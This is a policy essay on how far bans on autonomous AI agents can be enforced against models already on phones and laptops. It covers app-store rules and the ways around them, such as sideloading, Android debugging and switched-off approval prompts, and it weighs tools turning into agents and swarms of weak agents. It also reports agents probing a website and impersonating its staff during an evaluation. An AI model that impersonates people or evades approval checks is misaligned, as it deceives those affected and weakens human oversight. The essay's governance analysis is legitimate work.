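On phones, the most direct limits on autonomous action come from Google and Apple. An agent like OpenPhone has to see what other apps display and tap their buttons. On Android, an app can do this through the accessibility service, which exists to support tools such as screen readers for blind people. Google Play forbids apps from using this service to autonomously start, plan and carry out actions or decisions. This company policy is already in force and is close to a tool-AI restriction.

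The accessibility policy covers only one way of controlling a phone. It doesn't affect Mobile Actions, which turns on the flashlight by triggering Android's own system tools, or apps that use MCP to call tools that run on a server. The policy also treats an app that follows fixed steps chosen by the user differently from one in which a model makes the plan, even if both press the same buttons.

It also applies only to apps in Google's store. Android users can install apps from elsewhere, as many did with AI Edge Gallery before it reached the Play Store. In August 2025 Google announced that developers of such apps would have to verify their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026 and expanding from 2027. Identity checks make it easier to trace the maker of a harmful app, but they don't limit how much an agent can do. Android also has a debugging tool that lets a connected computer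 take screenshots and send taps to the phone. A model on a laptop can use this tool to operate the phone without an agent app on the phone.

Apple relies more on the design of the iPhone than on a rule about autonomy. Each app runs in its own sandbox, and iOS gives ordinary apps no general way to read another app's screen or press its buttons. An agent can use only the functions that Apple or other developers choose to offer, such as the actions in Apple's Shortcuts app. A local model could still call those functions, or tools on a server, in a long loop.

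Apple's App Store rules also forbid apps from downloading code that adds or changes features. Model weights are data, and apps such as PocketPal download them after installation. It is less clear whether the rule covers small programs that a model writes and the app runs, or new skills that an app downloads as web pages. Another rule requires an app to get permission before it shares personal data with an outside company's AI. This requirement doesn't apply if the model keeps all data on the phone.

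In the EU, iPhone owners can install apps from stores other than Apple's. Apple still checks these apps for malware and obvious faults, and the sandbox restricts them as much as any other app. An agent therefore gains much less freedom from being distributed outside Apple's store than outside Google's.

None of these store policies governs a typical laptop agent. Mac users can install programs from a website. The system asks for permission before a program controls other apps or reads protected folders, but once the owner agrees, the program keeps that access on every later run. Windows and Linux are at least as open. A user who follows the published instructions for connecting Qwen3-4B to OpenClaw goes through no app review, so the main permission needed is the user's own.

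## Arguments over whether the edge stock matters

Suppose a country forbids autonomous AI agents but allows AI that answers questions. Someone connects a downloaded Gemma 4 12B to OpenClaw, turns off the confirmations and has it sort a folder of photos. That person has broken the law, but whether the law has failed depends on why the country passed it.

### Three aims

One aim might be to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. No model on a phone or laptop is close to that. Even the strongest models in data centres have trouble with ordinary office work. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work. A laptop model might help with the programming in a secret project to build superintelligence, but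 the project would still need a large cluster of data-centre chips, and inspectors could look for those.

A country might instead want to prevent serious harm by autonomous agents, such as large-scale fraud or damage to computer systems. A phone-sized model fails most long tasks but could still do harm that takes only a few simple steps. A laptop-sized model could do more, especially where it can try repeatedly and a program can check each attempt. The worst harms probably require a stronger model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) names GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the open-weight models that can do much of the coding and agent work that customers pay Anthropic for. Both are too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 could exploit software flaws before users received the fixes.

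If the aim is to keep a person answerable for every AI action, the model's ability hardly matters. A strict rule would forbid even FunctionGemma's turning on a flashlight, because it doesn't show the user the call first. But the phone has an owner whom a court can hold responsible. That gets harder when the agent acts through someone else's server, or when no record remains of who started it.

| Aim | What a phone-sized model could defeat | What a laptop-sized model could defeat | How much evasion the aim can tolerate |
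|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent superintelligence | Nothing | Nothing alone; it might help a hidden project a little | None, but very few people could manage it |
| Prevent serious harm by agents | Protection against short, simple harms | Protection against some harder ones, with retries | Some, depending on how bad each harm is |
| Keep a person answerable | The rule itself, with any unapproved action | The rule itself, with wider access to files and programs | A good deal, since most breaches are trivial |

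### Copies that nobody can recall

Saved copies of a model keep working after its developer removes it from its website. The number of copies may fall as people delete files and replace phones, but anyone who wants to keep a model can move it to a new machine in minutes. The copies that disappear will mostly be ones that nobody was using, and a person who intends to run a forbidden agent is the least likely to lose one.

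Owners can also improve old weights. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company Nvidia, estimates that fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours on a graphics processor. It also describes how to replace a large model inside an agent. A developer records the requests that the agent sends to the large model, removes private data, groups the requests into recurring tasks and fine-tunes a small model on each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. This procedure does not require new weights. If a law permitted tool AI, a large model could legally supply the training examples, one answer at a time.

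The Nvidia paper argues that small models are good enough for many of the requests an agent sends to a model, and that they are easier to adapt and cheaper. It defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. It cites Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models as the default.

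Both papers mainly discuss small models as parts of agents. The Nvidia paper describes one design in which ordinary code controls the job and calls a small model for each narrow language task. In another, a language model controls the job, and the paper suggests a large model for that role and small ones for the tasks it hands out. The survey also reserves large models for long chains of reasoning, very long texts and safety-critical decisions. This agrees with the tests, in which small models do much better on single calls than on whole tasks. Someone with old weights could therefore build a fairly reliable agent for one repetitive job if they wrote and maintained the code around it. It would be much harder to use the same weights to build an agent that can pursue whatever goal its owner types in.

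### Why owners might turn tools into agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that a world with only tool AI would be unstable. People want to arrive, he points out, and directions are only a means to that. A person who approves each step also slows the work down. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the total time and the AI becomes *k* times faster, Amdahl's law gives

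speedup = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)

When *h* is one half, no improvement to the AI can more than double the overall speed. The ten-step task that takes a Galaxy S26 Ultra about 20 seconds would take about 70 seconds if the user spent five seconds approving each step. Doubling the model's speed would save about 10 seconds, while removing the approvals would save 50.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose what data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. An agent can always refrain from acting, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. Much of this argument is about training new models, and a model already on a laptop doesn't learn from its actions unless someone retrains it. The argument about speed applies to existing copies too, since any owner can delete the approval step.

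Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and agents are still considerably worse at long tasks on a phone. He accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, though he thinks the pressure to adopt agents will remain. His reading list includes a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, which argues that narrow tool AI will win economically despite the advantages of agents. So far, AI companies have mostly favored agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

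A tool could also propose becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI asked for the best plan may suggest one in which it does the work, because it is the most capable resource its user has. Even without that, *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues, better tool models give a head start to whoever builds an agent later. The essay considers banning agents while promoting tools, but doubts that the ban would hold. It also raises the opposite possibility, speeding up work on agents so that they arrive before tools become too good at planning. That is a drastic response to a doubt about enforcement, but the head start is a real problem for tool-AI restrictions, because each improvement in the permitted models also improves the agent that someone can make from them in an afternoon.

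### Many weak agents

A million weak agents might together achieve what one can't, for example by voting on answers. But voting helps only on questions that each agent usually gets right. If 101 copies of a model make independent errors and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

Copies of the same file also tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then *n* copies are worth about

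*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten.

Having many agents helps more when the work is many separate, easy jobs, such as writing a slightly different message to each of a million people. Harder projects need coordination, which takes small models a lot of computation. If 1,000 agents each send a 100-token message to all the others, each agent must read about 100,000 tokens per round. That would take the Galaxy 26 seconds at its published speed, and phone-sized models are bad at finding the right passage in so much text. A central server could sort the messages, but then investigators would have one machine to find and shut down.

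Agents that act on other people's systems also leave traces. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that agents had probed its website and impersonated its staff during an outside evaluation, and it could name the company involved, Trajectory Labs. But a company running a test is much easier to identify than someone who hides by using other people's hacked laptops, so traceability deters careless users more than determined criminals.

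The concern about superintelligence would be the combined computing power of many devices. A million phones like the Galaxy could in theory do as many operations per second as 30,000 H100s running at half speed. To train one model together, the phones would have to exchange updates to its parameters. A full update for a model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters is 8 GB, which takes more than 20 minutes to upload at 50 megabits per second, and training takes many thousands of updates. Some methods exchange much less data, but the phones would still overheat, go offline and run out of battery. This threat comes from the phones' processors, so it would be the same if no phone held a copy of Gemma.

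### A ban with many exceptions

Even if no single private agent does much harm, a ban that millions of people ignore might lose its meaning. Nobody knows whether millions run agents, because app and download counts don't separate people who do from people who only chat.

Most laws also work despite some evasion. Copyright law has never stopped people from copying films at home, but it does stop cinemas from showing pirated ones. A ban on agents could keep them out of banks, hospitals and large companies even if some people still ran them on their own laptops.

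An exemption for private devices would have to be narrow. If the law exempted every agent that runs on a user's own device, companies would have a reason to move their agents out of data centres and into phone apps, and one popular app could put an agent on 100 million phones. A government could avoid this by applying the ban to anyone who supplies an agent to the public, wherever the agent runs. Under a treaty, tolerating more agents would also make it harder to notice the few that matter.

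### How soon frontier performance reaches consumer hardware

Those who think the edge stock doesn't matter point out that it is weak compared with the frontier, the best models available anywhere. In 2025 Epoch AI measured this gap for open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It fitted one trend line to the best scores overall and another to the best scores among these models, then averaged the time between the two lines.

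| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, people's preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that new frontier capabilities are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". It adds that billions of people can access models that run on a personal computer. The second claim is too strong, since few personal computers have a graphics card with 32 GB of memory, and phone apps can use far less.

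The lag is probably longer for agents too. None of the four measures mainly tests long tasks, and Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also assumed conversations of only 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, by its figures, the cache would grow from 6.6 to 15 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB), and the largest model that fits on the card would shrink from about 40 billion to about 25 billion parameters.

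Epoch AI's later estimates cover open-weight models of any size, including those that need a server. In May 2026 it put their average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. That was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

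The evidence on how far phone models lag is little more than one comparison. The investor Tunguz writes that Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o on HumanEval after 23 months. HumanEval is an easy public test that asks for short programs, so the lag for whole tasks could be much longer.

A short lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60.

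The lag between frontier models and those that run on consumer hardware gives only temporary protection. If the lag stays at a year, consumer devices will run models with today's frontier performance next year. The weakness of existing copies is therefore a good reason not to worry about them only if no better models follow.

### A frozen stock and a continuing flow

People replace their copies with better ones every few months as long as developers keep publishing new weights. If developers stop, the stock is frozen and people keep only the models they already have.

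Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Suppose consumer models are *L* years behind when releases stop, and frontier models keep improving at the same rate. After *t* years,

gap ≈ 14 × (*L* + *t*) points

With a lag of six to twelve months, the gap starts at 7 to 14 points and reaches 35 to 42 after two years. Banks and software companies defending themselves with newer models would gain a growing advantage over attackers using old ones. But if the restriction also stopped frontier development or banned defensive agents, that advantage would grow more slowly or not at all.

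At the same rate, each year a restriction is delayed would make the frozen stock about 14 points better, assuming consumer models keep pace with the frontier, and no later law could undo that improvement. Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a year's delay would add nearly twice that difference.

Suppose frontier models acquire a dangerous ability and consumer hardware follows *L* months later. To keep the ability off private devices, governments need

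time to notice the danger + time to make and enforce a rule < *L*

For a gaming card, *L* is roughly 6 to 12 months. The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only a year after they began to apply. Governments would therefore need a rule ready in advance, perhaps one that takes effect when a model fails a safety test. They would have longer to keep the same ability off phones if Tunguz's 23 months is about right.

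After a freeze, existing devices could still get somewhat better models for a time. PrismML had already compressed a 27-billion-parameter laptop model to fit on an iPhone, and later phones may have more memory. People would still have the large open-weight models, such as GLM 5.3, and could use their output to train smaller models. A freeze that covered only the major developers would leave all of this legal.

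Training will also require less compute over time. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the rate cited in the MIRI draft treaty, training a model like Qwen3-4B would fall below the draft's monitoring threshold in about four years. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold yearly fall, which would shorten this to two and a half years. The factor of 60 suggested in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* would shorten it to about 13 months. A commenter on that post notes that reasoning models break the link between the compute needed for training and for use, so a model that takes little compute to train may still take a lot to run. All three rates also depend on researchers continuing to find improvements. But if any of them holds, a freeze that limits only large training runs will no longer prevent people from training such models within a few years.

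### The levers that remain

Governments have the most influence over new releases, because only a few developers make the models that most people download. In November 2026, Alibaba kept the weights of its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, closed and strengthened security in its latest models amid concern about cyber risks from open weights, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). It released a smaller Qwen4 for laptops in December. A law could require developers to withhold some models' weights, but it should set the threshold by testing what a model can do as an agent, because a size limit would become outdated sooner. VentureBeat reported that Qwen3.5-9B beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has about 13 times as many parameters.

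A limit on releases would hurt researchers who study a model's weights directly or test it without the developer's permission. It would also slow the improvement of private and offline AI, which PrismML promotes as a way for an agent to work on personal files without sending them to a company. People would keep the offline models they already had. The limit would work only if at least the United States and China joined, because a file published in one country is available everywhere.

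App stores can act faster and reach most phone users, but their rules have almost no effect on laptops. Google Play's limit on autonomous use of the accessibility service shows that a store can forbid one way for a model to act without forbidding the model itself. Such rules can also block useful automation, including for disabled people, and they leave the decision to two companies.

An operating system could require a person's approval before any program sends money, deletes many files or messages a stranger. This would work equally well for every model, without anyone having to inspect private conversations. Its weakness is that it relies on the person's judgment. Gwern argues that people check a system less as they come to trust it, and that overseers lose the skill to catch its mistakes. Users who are asked often would get used to tapping "yes", so the system should ask only about the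 few actions that are hard to undo. Laptop owners could still install an operating system without the check.

Future chips could in theory refuse to run unapproved models. This would be the most burdensome measure and the slowest to take effect, since people would keep using old devices for years. A chip that had to contact a licensing server would prevent offline use, and one that reported what it ran would monitor people in their homes. The chip also couldn't easily tell whether a model was chatting or choosing commands, because the arithmetic is the same. For models as weak as those on today's phones, such a measure would be far out of proportion to the danger.

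Rules on conduct intrude little on privacy and, like approval checks in the operating system, apply to copies that people already have. A law could make whoever starts an agent responsible for what it does, much as many countries make owners responsible for their dogs. This would almost directly serve the aim of keeping a person answerable, and it would give people a reason to keep approvals turned on. It also wouldn't restrict research or offline use. But it works mostly after the harm, and only when investigators can find the person. That is acceptable for a deleted folder or a wrong payment, but it doesn't help against a harm so large that punishing someone afterwards would be pointless.
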